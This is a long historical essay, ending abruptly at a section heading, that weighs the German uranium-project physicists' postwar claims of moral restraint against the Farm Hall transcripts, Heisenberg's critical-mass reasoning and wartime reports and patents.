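# Judging Researchers' Retrospective Claims of Principled Restraint in Weapons and AI Programs

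## What did the German physicists claim, and about what?

Between 1939 and 1945, about 70 to 100 German scientists worked on nuclear fission for the German state, in what historians call the uranium project. They did not build an atomic bomb. After the United States dropped two on Japan in August 1945, several of the Germans said or implied that they had never really wanted one. Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the scientific side of the American mission that captured them, thought this was nonsense. He believed they had tried to develop the bomb but had failed to understand it.

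A retrospective claim of restraint is a statement, made after the event, that one declined, delayed or opposed work for reasons of principle. It is hard for others to tell whether there was a choice, because work can fail to happen for many reasons, including a lack of money, orders or know-how. The person who says "we chose not to" picks out the creditable reason, usually at a time when the credit is worth having. Weapons scientists in other countries have made such claims, as have staff who left AI laboratories over safety and AI companies that say they held back on principle. The German case is a good one to learn from because so much of the record survives, including transcripts from hidden microphones, secret wartime reports and private letters.

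### Fission, reactors and bombs

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium struck by neutrons yields much lighter elements. Their former colleague Lise Meitner, by then in exile in Sweden, and her nephew Otto Robert Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus was splitting, a process called fission. Each split releases energy and a few neutrons, which can split more nuclei and release more neutrons in a chain reaction.

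Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting, and about 0.7 percent uranium-235, which splits easily. A reactor (the Germans said "uranium machine") sustains a steady chain reaction in natural uranium using a moderator, a material such as heavy water or very pure graphite that slows the neutrons down. Slow neutrons are far more likely to split uranium-235 before uranium-238 absorbs them. The reaction produces heat. A bomb needs nearly pure fissile material, meaning material that splits as easily as uranium-235 does. It has no moderator and uses fast neutrons, so the whole reaction is over in about a millionth of a second.

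It also needs a critical mass, the smallest amount of fissile material that sustains a chain reaction. In a smaller lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface. The critical mass of uranium-235 is some tens of kilograms. Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain in 1940, estimated about one pound, which was far too low but made a bomb look practicable. Amand Lucas, writing in Europhysics News (2007), follows the historian Paul Lawrence Rose in holding that Heisenberg arrived at several tons in the same year. What Heisenberg believed is still in dispute, and it matters a good deal for questions of motive, because someone who thinks a bomb takes tons of a material that nobody can yet separate by the gram is not giving up much by declining to build one.

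There are two ways to get fissile material. One is to separate uranium-235 from uranium-238, which is slow and expensive because the two are chemically the same and differ only slightly in weight. The other is to run a reactor, where uranium-238 that absorbs a neutron turns, in steps, into element 94, now called plutonium. Plutonium splits about as easily as uranium-235, and ordinary chemistry can extract it. Since a reactor can produce both power and material for a bomb, "we were only building a reactor" doesn't show what the reactor was for. The historian Mark Walker studied papers of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin that had been returned from Russian archives. In *Eine Waffenschmiede* (2005), he concluded that Heisenberg and the colleagues around him knew perfectly well that reactors and isotope separation were two paths to atomic bombs, and that they were "clearly ambivalent"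 about the work.

### The uranium project, 1939 to 1945

In April 1939 Paul Harteck, a physical chemist in Hamburg, wrote to the German Army about the prospect of nuclear explosives. In September, two weeks into the war, the Army Ordnance Office began calling the scientists together. It soon took over the Berlin institute and put Kurt Diebner, one of its own physicists, in charge. Diebner's young assistant Erich Bagge suggested bringing in his former teacher Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate and co-founder of quantum mechanics, who became the project's leading theorist. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a diplomat's son and Heisenberg's close friend and younger colleague, worked on the theory with him. Hahn went on studying the products of fission. Max von Laue, another Nobel laureate, worked at the same institute but took no part in the uranium research, which later made him a useful witness.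 Walther Gerlach, a Munich physicist, joined late and ran the project from January 1944.

By the end of 1941 the scientists were convinced that a reactor could work. Walker, in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (1990), judges that they were then almost exactly level with the Americans and British. The Army then reviewed the project. A 150-page report, probably by Diebner and some of the younger scientists, recommended an industrial effort to build a working reactor and produce fissile material, but described a bomb as a rather distant prospect. Army Ordnance refused because the campaign in Russia had stalled and scarce materials were needed more for other weapons. The Army withdrew during the first half of 1942, and the project continued as laboratory research under the Reich Research Council, a more or less civilian body.

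Historians differ slightly on when the Army made its decision. Walker places it more than half a year before June 1942, when Heisenberg and others briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister. Kant (2002), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, connects the Army's loss of interest with a conference in February 1942 and places the final arrangements after the June meeting. On either account, the Army had lost interest before the physicists briefed Speer. The work then continued slowly, short of uranium and heavy water and increasingly disrupted by the war. The last experiment, in a rock cellar in the village of Haigerloch in early 1945, came close to a self-sustaining chain reaction but did not reach one. Allied troops captured the leading scientists that spring. From July 1945 the British held ten of them, including all eight named here, at Farm Hall, a country house near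 Cambridge with microphones in the walls.

### Five claims

What the physicists said afterwards comes to at least five different claims, which their defenders and their critics have both tended to run together. In rising order of the credit they ask for:

1. A bomb was not feasible in wartime.
2. We were never asked to make one.
3. We were glad not to.
4. We did not want to.
5. We prevented it.

On 7 August 1945, the day after Hiroshima, Laue was already mixing practical and moral explanations for why Germany had no bomb. In a letter to his son in America, which Walker reproduces in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, he wrote that the physicists would never have got the resources, that nobody had believed in a bomb in the near future, and that "basically none of us wanted to place such a weapon into Hitler's hands." He listed these reasons as if each strengthened the others, but they are at least partly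 rival explanations. If the lack of resources was enough to stop a bomb, then the physicists' reluctance, however real, isn't needed to explain why Germany didn't have one.

"Not feasible" is a claim about German industry, and one can check it against production figures, engineering estimates and what the scientists told officials at the time. It holds up well. In Der Spiegel's *Interview with the Spiegel Magazine* (1967), Heisenberg argued that the Americans, with far more scientists and material and no air raids, still had no bomb when the war with Germany ended. Ryan Dahn, in Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022), reports that most historians accept Walker's account, in which Nazi officials and scientists alike thought a weapon would come too late for a war they expected to win quickly. Whether Germany could have built a bomb is a separate question from whether the physicists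 thought it could, and only their beliefs are evidence of their motives. Here the two seem to agree, though in 1942 the physicists believed that a bomb would take too long, not that it was impossible.

The claim that the German physicists were "never asked" can be checked against orders, budgets and minutes of meetings. Heisenberg correctly told Der Spiegel that there was never a genuine effort "ordered from above and financed", with thousands of people in it. But that rules out only a large, funded effort. The Army had set the project up with weapons in mind, Walker calls it a nuclear weapons program without qualification, and the report of early 1942 shows people inside the project asking the Army for the next step. "Never asked" also undercuts any claim that the physicists refused. In *Research in Germany on the Technical Application of Atomic Energy* (1947), an article for *Nature*, Heisenberg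 wrote that they had been "spared the decision" whether to aim at bombs. Klaus Gottstein, who writes in Heisenberg's defence, similarly says that the outcome of 1942 spared him from having to choose between joining a large bomb project and risking his life by refusing. Heisenberg may have been lucky in this way, but that doesn't support the idea that he turned anything down.

The best evidence that someone was glad is something private that they wrote before knowing how things would turn out. Hahn's diary comes close. In the entry for 6 August 1945, which Kant quotes, Hahn recalled being happy in 1939 or 1940 to hear that a bomb could come only after a working reactor, which was years away, and added that he was now glad Germany had lacked the means. But Hahn dated the entry to the day of Hiroshima, so the earlier happiness is a memory. (Kant thinks Hahn was probably the only one of the group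 with really serious scruples.) Much later, in Ermenc's *Interview mit Werner Heisenberg*, a conversation from August 1967, Heisenberg similarly recalled that the government's lack of interest in a bomb "made us very happy". Perhaps it did, but someone can do all the weapons work they are told to do and still be pleased when the funding stops, so being pleased does not show that they held anything back.

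The claim "We did not want to" is harder to assess, because it is partly about what would have happened in other circumstances. Nobody can observe what Heisenberg would have done if a bomb had looked feasible in two years and the state had demanded one. But where the scientists had some freedom, we can look at what they proposed, how hard they pushed, and what else they spent their time on. Kant notes that by the middle of the war Heisenberg was publishing on elementary particles and Weizsäcker on the origin of the planets, and asks whether people keen on a bomb would have done that. This reasonably suggests a lack of keenness, but Kant attributes that lack mostly to boredom with technical and military problems, and much less to ethics.

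People can also make the same claim for very different reasons. In April 1948 Heisenberg wrote to the mathematician Bartel van der Waerden that he would have considered it a crime to make atomic bombs for Hitler. In 1967 he told Ermenc, "We definitely did not want to get into this bomb business," but said that he would not like to idealize this. He said they had also been thinking of their own safety, since thousands of people working for years with nothing to show for it could have had "extremely disagreeable consequences" for those in charge. Someone with a conscience and someone afraid of failing a dictator might behave the same way in a meeting. In Dahn's reading of the Farm Hall transcripts, the ten men there would each have answered differently, so any statement about what "we" or "the German physicists" wanted is likely to be false of some of them.

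The remaining claim, "we prevented it", is about cause and effect. It requires an act, a moment when the decision could have gone the other way, and some reason to think that the act changed the outcome. Heisenberg's 1947 article hints at such a claim. In a passage quoted by Europhysics News, he says that the physicists had "consciously striven" from the start to keep control of the project, and that they used their influence with officials as experts to steer it towards a reactor. Twenty years later he was more specific, telling Ermenc that at the June 1942 meeting they had deliberately asked for very little money so that Speer would not take the project seriously enough to order a bomb. Weizsäcker described a different act. He told the American broadcaster WGBH that he and Heisenberg had gone to see Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941 in the hope that physicists on both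 sides would agree not to make bombs. Walker rejects this account in an overview for the Deutsches Museum in Munich. He thinks Heisenberg was trying to find out how far the Americans had got. The strongest versions of the prevention story are in books by Robert Jungk (1956) and Thomas Powers (1993).

If the Army had already decided against an industrial effort, the physicists' modest request for money in June cannot have caused that decision. The request might still have kept Speer from reopening the question, since he was interested in the project and Heisenberg says the physicists feared an order to build. But that claim would need evidence that Speer was otherwise inclined to go ahead. By Heisenberg's own account, the physicists had just told Speer, sincerely, that a bomb was years away, which would have put off most armaments ministers in the summer of 1942 however much money the physicists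 requested.

Walker's more general objection is that the claim is implausible on its face, because the scientists had no reason to work to prevent something they knew could not and would not be done before the war ended. If "not feasible" is true, that is a reason to doubt "we prevented it". Walker finds both claims in Heisenberg's article, a paragraph apart. The second-to-last paragraph explains that until 1942 the leadership expected a short war and had no use for weapons that would take long to develop, and that afterwards it was too late. Walker calls this an excellent summary and says that Heisenberg's conclusion would have been unimpeachable had he stopped there, before the final paragraph about keeping control.

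Heisenberg did not always make so strong a moral claim. He told Der Spiegel in July 1967 that he would never support the thesis that the German physicists had been morally superior to the Americans, and that the armaments leadership had been "totally correctly informed about everything". Eight weeks later he told Ermenc about the deliberately small request. The two interviews do not strictly contradict each other, since he could have given a minister accurate facts and still asked him for too little, but they give quite different impressions of his character.

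One of these claims can be false without being a lie. A liar knows that the statement is false and wants other people to believe it. In self-deception, speakers come to believe the story too, because their wish to think well of themselves biases how they treat the evidence. In sincere reconstruction, people get their own reasons wrong without any such wish, because they rebuild the past from fragments and from what they have learned since. Historians of the uranium project disagree about which of these explanations fits. Laue later called the account that took shape at Farm Hall the *Lesart*, German for "version", and Lucas regards it as a conscious, self-serving revision of history. Kant thinks that the scientists all succumbed to their own myth. Charles Frank, the physicist who introduced the published transcripts, was gentler. He thought that once the Germans had given up work on a bomb,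 for whatever reason, "it would be only human to reinforce that decision with a sense of virtue."

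## What do the Farm Hall recordings show?

Frank supposed that the sense of virtue came after the decision. We can partly check this, because British intelligence was listening on 6 August 1945, when the physicists first had to explain to one another why they had no bomb. The transcripts record what the men said that August, but they contain only memories of what the men had wanted in 1939 or 1942, and the men were already prisoners when they shared those memories.

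### How the British made the transcripts

The listeners used microphones in the bedrooms and living rooms to record conversations on shellac discs. After transcribing the parts they wanted, they resurfaced and reused the discs, so no recording survives. Dahn, in Physics Today, points out that a transcript doesn't preserve tone of voice. We can't tell whether Weizsäcker said "on principle" earnestly, hopefully, or to cheer up his miserable colleagues. The transcribers also didn't always know who was speaking. They labelled the person who blamed Hahn for the bomb at dinner on 6 August only "(?) VOICE".

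*Bomb Apologetics* (1995), by the physicist Bernstein and the Heisenberg biographer Cassidy, reports that the listeners transcribed and translated only conversations of special intelligence value, mostly talk about what the Germans knew. Major T. H. Rittner, the officer in charge, then excerpted and summarized the translations in a report every week or two, so historians have only part of what the listeners selected. The first copy went to General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme.

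One of the strongest moral statements in the August reports survives only as a paraphrase by Rittner, a British major. In it, Heisenberg tells Hahn that the physicists might have succeeded if they had cared only about a victory for Hitler, "whereas in fact they did not want him to win".

Only a few passages of the original German survive. One sentence of Weizsäcker's shows how much this can matter. In the original wartime translation, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, he says, "It is not a question that we were very nearly as far" as the Allies. Bernstein and Cassidy print "There is no question that we were very nearly as far". The first version seems to mean that how far the Germans had got was beside the point, which is how Walker reads it, while the second is a boast. The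 German edition published in 1993 can't settle the wording, because it is a translation back from the English, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Farm Hall Transcripts* page.

Editors have also introduced errors. In the original translation, Bagge complains that Heisenberg was not the right man to lead the work. In the version Bernstein published in The New York Review of Books in 1992, Bagge complains about Weizsäcker instead.

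Goudsmit and Groves used parts of the reports in their memoirs, each for his own purposes, but for 47 years nobody outside government could check the context. The British government kept the reports secret until early 1992, when it released them after a petition whose signers included the presidents of the Royal Society and the British Academy. By then Heisenberg, Hahn, Laue, Gerlach and Harteck were all dead, so nobody could ask them what they had meant.

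It is reasonable to treat the Farm Hall conversations as private, because the men said things they would hardly have said if they had suspected that the British were listening. Early on, Diebner wondered aloud whether there were microphones in the house. Heisenberg laughed and said the British didn't know "the real Gestapo methods". The men also talked about what to hide from the British. On the night of 6 August, Gerlach warned Hahn that one could not say in front of an Englishman "that we didn't try hard enough", and the group agreed to play cards as usual so as not to look worried.

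Even in private, though, each man was speaking to colleagues he would have to work with again, some of whom he blamed for the failure. The men had also been thinking about how valuable they seemed to the Allies. In mid-June, before they reached Farm Hall, Heisenberg had told Rittner that the Allies were probably judging them by captured papers, and that their experiments had got much further than the papers showed.

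### The night of 6 August

Shortly before dinner, Rittner told Hahn that the BBC had announced the dropping of an atomic bomb. Hahn said he felt personally responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths, because his discovery had made the bomb possible. He needed a good deal of alcohol before he could go down to dinner, where he told the others.

The interned German scientists didn't believe the news of the atomic bomb. Heisenberg asked whether the announcement had used the word "uranium". Told that it had not, he decided that the bomb had nothing to do with atoms and suggested that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed the authorities. A little later he thought it might be a new chemical explosive. Hahn taunted him that if the Americans really had a uranium bomb, "you're all second-raters".

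This disbelief would have been hard to fake, and the speakers had no one to fake it for. It shows that as late as August 1945 several of the leading Germans thought a bomb was beyond anyone's reach. At the same meal, Karl Wirtz, who had designed reactor experiments under Heisenberg, said, "I'm glad we didn't have it." He said this before the nine o'clock news confirmed that the bomb was real and before anyone had proposed a moral explanation, so it is probably the best evidence of plain relief in the record. But Diebner, who had worked for the Army, said, "We always thought we would need two years for one bomb." Bernstein thinks anyone asking what the Germans intended should keep this remark in mind, and it at least suggests that someone had worked out a schedule.

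At nine the whole group listened to the official announcement, and this time they believed it. The talk then turned to whether they could have done the same. Almost all the reasons they gave were practical. Harteck said they could never have employed 56,000 workmen. Diebner said officials had cared only about immediate results. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 they "wouldn't have had the moral courage" to tell the government to put 120,000 men on the job. (From the context, "moral courage" here means something like nerve. He isn't describing a scruple.)

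Right after that remark, Weizsäcker said he believed the Germans had not built a bomb because all the physicists "didn't want to do it, on principle". If they had all wanted Germany to win the war, he said, they would have succeeded. Hahn answered, "I don't believe that but I am thankful we didn't succeed."

Heisenberg's position that evening was more modest than Weizsäcker's. He said that the German scientists had been "not 100% anxious to do it", but that the state trusted them so little that it would have been hard to get a bomb project approved even if they had wanted one. Bernstein and Cassidy object that by 1942 the state trusted him well enough to let him travel to occupied countries and to Switzerland. A little later Heisenberg said that he had been sure they could build a reactor, had never thought they would make a bomb, and was "really glad that it was to be an engine and not a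 bomb". He claimed to have been glad of the outcome but not to have brought it about, and that claim is compatible with nearly every account of why the Army lost interest.

Weizsäcker contradicted himself as he kept pressing his point. He had said that the German scientists would have succeeded if they had wanted victory, but a few minutes later he said that they had all been convinced a bomb could not be finished during the war. Then he said that they must admit they "didn't want to succeed", and added that even with American energy and determination they would certainly have failed, because the Allies would have bombed the factories. If so, wanting it more would have made no difference. He seems to have been trying out explanations to see which would hold up, though he may just have been upset and talking fast.

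Others disputed Weizsäcker's history as well as his logic. After midnight he said that in Germany "even the scientists said it couldn't be done". Bagge replied that this was not true, and that Weizsäcker himself had been at a meeting in Berlin on 8 September 1939 where someone remarked that it was an open question whether one ought to do such a thing. The physicist Walther Bothe then stood up and said, "Gentlemen, it must be done." Bagge recalled that everyone had agreed, but Weizsäcker remembered half of them being against it. Harteck thought that 90 percent had been against it because they hadn't understood it, and that a third of those who did understand it were also opposed. By Bagge's account, all three men had attended the meeting, which was only six years earlier.

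Later, alone with Diebner, Bagge called it "absurd" for Weizsäcker to say he had not wanted the project to succeed. That might be true of Weizsäcker, Bagge said, "but not for all of us". Bagge had a grievance, since he said he had built his isotope separation apparatus against Heisenberg's wishes. But he was in effect admitting, to a friend and in captivity, that he himself had wanted the project to work. The admission did him no credit, and I can't think of a reason for him to invent it.

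Gerlach, who had run the project since 1944, took the news worst. He went to his room and sobbed, and Rittner thought Gerlach saw himself as a defeated general. When Hahn asked whether he was depressed because the Americans had done it better, Gerlach said yes. He had told Laue and Harteck a little earlier that he had never "for a moment" thought of a bomb, but he now told Hahn that he had thought of it "as a thing of the future", with which a man could achieve anything by threats alone.

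Gerlach feared going home. He said Germans would look on the physicists as "the ones who have sabotaged everything". Wirtz thought that a German court looking into the failure would be very dangerous for them. This complicates the usual account of their incentives, because although having been unwilling to build a bomb helped them with the Allies, having been unable to build one might have been safer among other Germans in August 1945.

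### From conversation to memorandum

The men had the newspapers by the next morning. Weizsäcker told Laue that it would be a long time before they could clear themselves in the eyes of their countrymen. He then gave the most polished version of the story so far. He said history would record that the Americans and the English had made "this ghastly weapon of war", while the Germans, under Hitler, had peacefully developed a workable engine.

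Bernstein and Cassidy see here the full implications of what Laue later called the *Lesart*. The account was also factually wrong, because the Germans had no workable engine. *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment* quotes Heisenberg's postwar statement in *Nature* that the material for the final experiment "was just insufficient". The Americans had had a working reactor since December 1942. Weizsäcker had misread a newspaper report to mean that the Allies had no reactor, and he also concluded from this that German work would still be of considerable value. Heisenberg, under the same impression, saw "a possibility of making money".

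Two other statements by Heisenberg suggest how fast a recollection can shift. On the evening of the 6th, he recalled a Foreign Office man asking him about a year before whether the Americans could drop a uranium bomb on Dresden, and said he had replied "No" with complete conviction. On the 7th, he recalled an SS official asking in July 1944 whether the Americans could produce an atomic bomb, and said he had answered that it was absolutely possible. These may have been two conversations with different questions. But he recalled giving a correct answer only after he had taken in the news.

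On 8 August the group settled on a written statement about its wartime work. Walker says the older men began drafting it once they had learned enough from the radio and newspapers. They wrote that a bomb "did not appear feasible at the time", given the technical means Germany had. Dahn notes that this differs from parts of the recorded conversation, in which Wirtz, for example, had said that everything would have been all right if they had started properly in 1939.

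The written sentence was about feasibility and left out Weizsäcker's "on principle." Perhaps the scientists thought the moral claim would sound bad to Germans, or perhaps too few of them believed it. A statement by ten people who disagree tends to include only what each of them is willing to sign. Something similar happened in September, when a British officer suggested a memorandum on their political convictions. Heisenberg said he could not in good conscience sign a declaration of anti-Nazi views if Diebner, a former party member, signed it too, and the finished text left politics out.

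### How much uranium did Heisenberg think a bomb needed?

The physics is easier to judge than the motives. At dinner on 6 August, Heisenberg said he could believe that the Americans had ten tons of slightly enriched uranium, but not of pure uranium-235. Hahn asked whether 30 kilograms would be enough, and Heisenberg said no. Hahn then asked why Heisenberg used to tell him that 50 kilograms were needed but was now saying two tons. Heisenberg preferred not to commit himself. He said it might be 50, 500 or 5,000 kilograms, and that they did not know the order of magnitude.

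Late that night, alone with Hahn, he tried to work it out. He began by admitting that "quite honestly I have never worked it out", because he had never believed one could get pure uranium-235. His reasoning then went like this:

1. A large explosion takes about 10²⁴ fissions, roughly the number of nuclei in a kilogram of uranium-235.
2. Each fission releases two neutrons, which split two more nuclei, so the number doubles with every generation. Since 2⁸⁰ is about 10²⁴, this takes 80 generations.
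3. A neutron travels about 6 centimetres, on average, before it causes a fission. This distance is its mean free path.
4. Each new neutron sets off in a random direction, so the path zigzags. After 80 steps of a random walk the typical distance from the start is the step length times the square root of 80, and 6 × √80 ≈ 54 centimetres.
5. The lump therefore needs a radius of about 54 centimetres, "and that would be about a ton".

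Even if the other steps were right, the last would not follow from them. A sphere of that radius has a volume of about 0.66 cubic metres, and uranium is about 19 times as dense as water, so it would weigh about 12.5 tonnes. Bernstein and Cassidy round this to 13 tons and note that this is three tons more than any bomber of the war could carry. They also give the real free path between fissions as about 17 centimetres, which would make the same method's answer even more absurd.

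But the main problem is the method. Heisenberg was asking how big the lump must be for a neutron's descendants to stay inside it for all 80 generations. A chain reaction doesn't need that, because it can continue even if some neutrons escape. If each fission releases two, the reaction keeps going as long as one of them, on average, splits another nucleus, so up to half can escape. Neutrons appear throughout the volume of the sphere and escape through its surface, and as a sphere grows, its volume increases faster than its surface. At some radius the gains just balance the losses, and the mass of that sphere is the critical mass. This calculation doesn't use the number of generations, which affects how big the explosion is but not whether the chain can sustain itself. Heisenberg also ignored that the uranium heats up and blows itself apart while the reaction is still running.

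As a crude rule, the critical radius is about as long as one free path. Bernstein and Cassidy say that Heisenberg's 6 centimetres would then give a critical mass of just 1 kilogram, but this looks like their own mistake, since a uranium sphere of that radius weighs about 17 kilograms. With the correct free path the rule gives nearly 400 kilograms, so it gives only a rough idea of the size. The real value for pure uranium-235 is 46 kilograms, according to *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021), which makes a sphere a little over 8 centimetres in radius. The Allies also took time to get close to this figure. In November 1941 an American scientific committee could only place the critical mass between 2 and 100 kilograms, and when work began at Los Alamos in March 1943 the estimate was about 60. Heisenberg's ton was some 20 times too much, and his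 method, with correct arithmetic, was off by a factor of about 270.

Although he was muddled about some things, in the same conversation he correctly explained that a bomb must use fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235, and that with slow neutrons the material would vaporize before much of it had reacted. So he knew, at least by August 1945, that a bomb was not just a big reactor.

On 14 August Heisenberg gave his colleagues a lecture on the subject, and this time he balanced the neutrons gained against the neutrons lost. Bernstein says in The New York Review of Books that he arrived at a critical mass of 16 kilograms. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) calls the lecture "a correct theory of the atomic bomb", while Walker says that Heisenberg still failed to give an accurate estimate. Both descriptions are fair, since his method was right but his figure was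 about a third of the true one.

Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, thought Heisenberg's two performances together proved that he "did not work on a bomb". *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* reports Bethe's argument that Heisenberg lacked a critical piece of information he could have derived at any time if he had tried, since a week of thinking was enough. Bernstein and Cassidy use the same facts against the *Lesart*, which they sum up as the claim that the German scientists knew how to build a bomb and could have done so, but refrained on principle. If Heisenberg had never worked out how much material a bomb needs, he did not know how to build one.

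I think both inferences are sound and compatible. Leaving the central calculation undone for five years is good evidence that someone was not trying to design a bomb, but it is no evidence of why. A man would leave it undone whether he found the idea repugnant or thought nobody could separate the isotopes, which is the reason Heisenberg gave Hahn.

The awkward evidence is Hahn's recollection that Heisenberg had once given a figure of 50 kilograms. That is close to the right answer, Hahn had no motive to invent it at dinner, and Heisenberg didn't deny having said it. An Army report of early 1942 also put the figure between 10 and 100 kilograms. Heisenberg may have picked up the number from somebody else's work, or from a rough estimate of his own, and never cared enough about it to remember where it came from. Walker attributes much of the confusion at Farm Hall to the scientists' desperate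 wish not to have been outdone and to the first news reports, which contained very little science. If Heisenberg wanted the bomb to be a bluff, he also had some reason to settle on a large number.

Some writers have argued instead that Heisenberg understood the bomb all along and chose to hide this from Hahn. Bernstein and Cassidy call the idea absurd. It seems strange that Heisenberg would hide this from a colleague who had just said he was thankful they had failed, and even stranger that he would then lecture on it a week later.

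### Laue's two letters

Laue, who had no uranium work of his own to excuse, left two accounts, and they do not agree.

Laue's letter of 7 August 1945 to his son Theodore combines missing resources, disbelief that a bomb could be built soon, and the statement that "basically none of us" wanted Hitler to have such a weapon. In a letter of 4 April 1959 to the publisher Paul Rosbaud, Laue recalled that after Hiroshima the prisoners talked a great deal about the conditions for an atomic explosion, and that Heisenberg lectured on them. According to Laue, the prisoners later developed the *Lesart* (version) in conversation at table that the German physicists had not really wanted the bomb, either because it was impossible in the time available or because they simply did not want it. He wrote that Weizsäcker led these discussions while Heisenberg was mostly silent, and added, "I did not hear the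 mention of any ethical point of view."

The 1945 record does not support that last sentence very well, though critics of the German physicists like to quote it. Weizsäcker said "on principle" on the first evening, when Rittner had all ten men together to hear the news. Laue himself gave his son a moral reason the next day. The 1959 letter could still be accurate if Laue meant only the later table talk, after the lecture of 14 August, or if he did not count unwillingness to arm Hitler as an ethical point of view, since one can oppose a dictator's victory on political grounds without objecting to the weapon. He may also have forgotten. He was writing nearly fourteen years later, and after Jungk's book had made heroes of his colleagues.

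Laue wrote the 1945 letter as a prisoner and had to send it through his captors, so he may have chosen his words with them in mind. He was also summing up for the whole group, the day after its members had started to argue about the subject. Bagge admitted that "none of us" was not true of him, and Heisenberg told Hahn that Gerlach had really wanted a German victory. The 1945 letter is closer to the events but repeats a story that was going round the house, while the later letter is more detached from that story but relies on an old man's memory. Neither shows that Laue was dishonest, but I would not rely much on either one alone.

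### Why the transcripts are not a smoking gun

Bernstein and Cassidy think it is clear enough that the scientists had convinced themselves a bomb was not feasible in wartime Germany, partly for sound economic reasons and partly because they overestimated the technical difficulties. After Hiroshima the scientists could not bear to say only that, so they claimed first that they had worked only on a peaceful reactor, then that they had not wanted a bomb, and finally that they had kept it from Hitler. Bernstein and Cassidy also ask why Weizsäcker, if he had objected on principle, offered the Army his idea for making a nuclear explosive in a reactor in 1940. This is a strong argument against the claim that he objected on principle throughout the war. But nobody at Farm Hall seems to have asked him which year he meant, and the argument is weaker if he was keen in 1940 and had cooled by 1942.

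Dahn is more sceptical about what anyone can learn from the transcripts. Historians and journalists expected their release in 1992 to settle the question of motive. Within a year, Thomas Powers published a book presenting Heisenberg as a resister who denied Hitler the bomb. In 1998, Paul Lawrence Rose used the same transcripts to argue that Heisenberg was morally as bad as the worst Nazis. Dahn thinks both men read their existing beliefs into the transcripts. In his view this is easy to do, because ten frightened and quarrelling people discussed the subject in so many ways that every theory has a quotation to support it. He sees the conversations as people working through a trauma for the first time, which rarely produces a consistent story.

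This seems right about motives, and it is a useful warning against building a case on one line. But a selective transcript can still show that someone said a thing, even though it is very poor evidence that something went unsaid. We can be fairly confident that Weizsäcker offered the moral explanation within hours of the news, that Hahn rejected it on the spot, and that Heisenberg said he had never worked out the critical mass. The men may also have voiced scruples on some other evening that went unrecorded because the listeners were waiting for talk about isotopes.

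Publication of the transcripts did not change the men's minds either. Bagge had complained in his Farm Hall diary that top physicists had done nothing to help isolate uranium-235, but in 1994 he claimed that German physicists had "never discussed" building a bomb during the war. In a 1993 interview, Weizsäcker said the transcripts had confirmed everything he and his colleagues had said in public.

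## What do the wartime documents show?

The physicists wrote the wartime papers before they had a defeat to explain, so the papers are better evidence of motive than most of what they said at Farm Hall. But they wrote most of them for officials who could cut off their money or send them to the front, which gave them good reason to make the work sound useful for the war. Salesmanship may partly explain their enthusiasm when they wrote about bombs, but it does less to explain why they sometimes left bombs out.

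### From reactor theory to a plutonium patent

Heisenberg set out the theory of a reactor for the Army in two secret reports, dated December 1939 and February 1940. He added that enriching uranium-235 was the only way to make an explosive far stronger than any existing one, and that the material would have to be almost pure. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) point out in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that he gave the explosive about half a page in 42 pages on reactors.

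In July 1940 Weizsäcker offered the Army an easier route, an explosive made from uranium-238 in a running reactor. (Walker credits him with element 94, plutonium. Popp and colleagues say that he first had element 93 in mind, which decays within days, and that an American paper put him right.)

By the summer of 1941, Weizsäcker had drafted a patent application, which was among the institute papers that came back from Russian archives. Karlsch and Walker (2005) quote from it at length in *New light on Hitler's bomb*. Weizsäcker claimed a "process for the explosive production of energy from the fission of element 94", which is plutonium. The process involved bringing together enough plutonium in one place, "for example a bomb", for most of the neutrons to cause new fissions instead of escaping. Karlsch and Walker call this "nothing less than a patent claim on a plutonium bomb". Weizsäcker also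 discussed the practical uses of uranium with Diebner, the Army's physicist, and noted afterwards that rocket engines would have to wait and that the urgent applications were heat engines and explosives.

This goes well beyond what a reluctant man would have had to do. In an interview published in 1993, which Walker quotes, Weizsäcker said that the bomb had never interested him technically. He had dreamed that if he was one of the few people who understood how to make one, the highest authorities, including Hitler, would have to talk to him. If that is true, he needed the state to take the bomb seriously, which is close to the opposite of objecting to it on principle.

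His other reports from 1941 are consistent with this. In March, after lecturing in Copenhagen, he told the Army that Bohr did not seem to know that Germans were working on uranium, and that "of course, I encouraged him in this belief". He also brought back copies of the latest American physics papers. In early September, just before he and Heisenberg left to see Bohr, he was still giving officials reasons to hurry. He sent the armed forces a Swedish newspaper's report of an Allied atomic bomb project and told the education ministry that the Americans were ahead in nuclear physics.

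The institute then filed a patent application that mentioned neither bombs nor explosives. Karlsch and Walker describe it as Weizsäcker's application, resubmitted on behalf of the whole institute with every reference to weapons removed. They suggest the references were removed either because a quick German victory no longer looked so certain by November 1941 or because the physicists had had a change of heart.

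Which explanation is better depends partly on the date of the application, and Walker has given two. In his article with Karlsch, he gives 3 November 1941. In *Eine Waffenschmiede*, published the same year as the article, he writes that Wirtz filed it on 28 August. If the August date is right, doubts about victory would explain less, because the German armies were still advancing fast through the Soviet Union. A change of heart would also have to predate the September trip to Copenhagen rather than result from it.

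Walker gives the two applications different titles in his notes, which suggests that the institute may have written a new application for a reactor rather than editing the old one. In that case, nobody would have had to delete anything. Walker points out that the patent office still had Weizsäcker's bomb claim on file.

The institute's language in general is better evidence of a change. Walker finds that from the end of August 1941 the word "bomb" almost disappears from its official papers and "explosive" becomes rare. The physicists seem to have stopped wanting to advertise the weapon, but they continued the work on reactors and isotope separation that would lead to it.

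### Signs of reluctance in 1941

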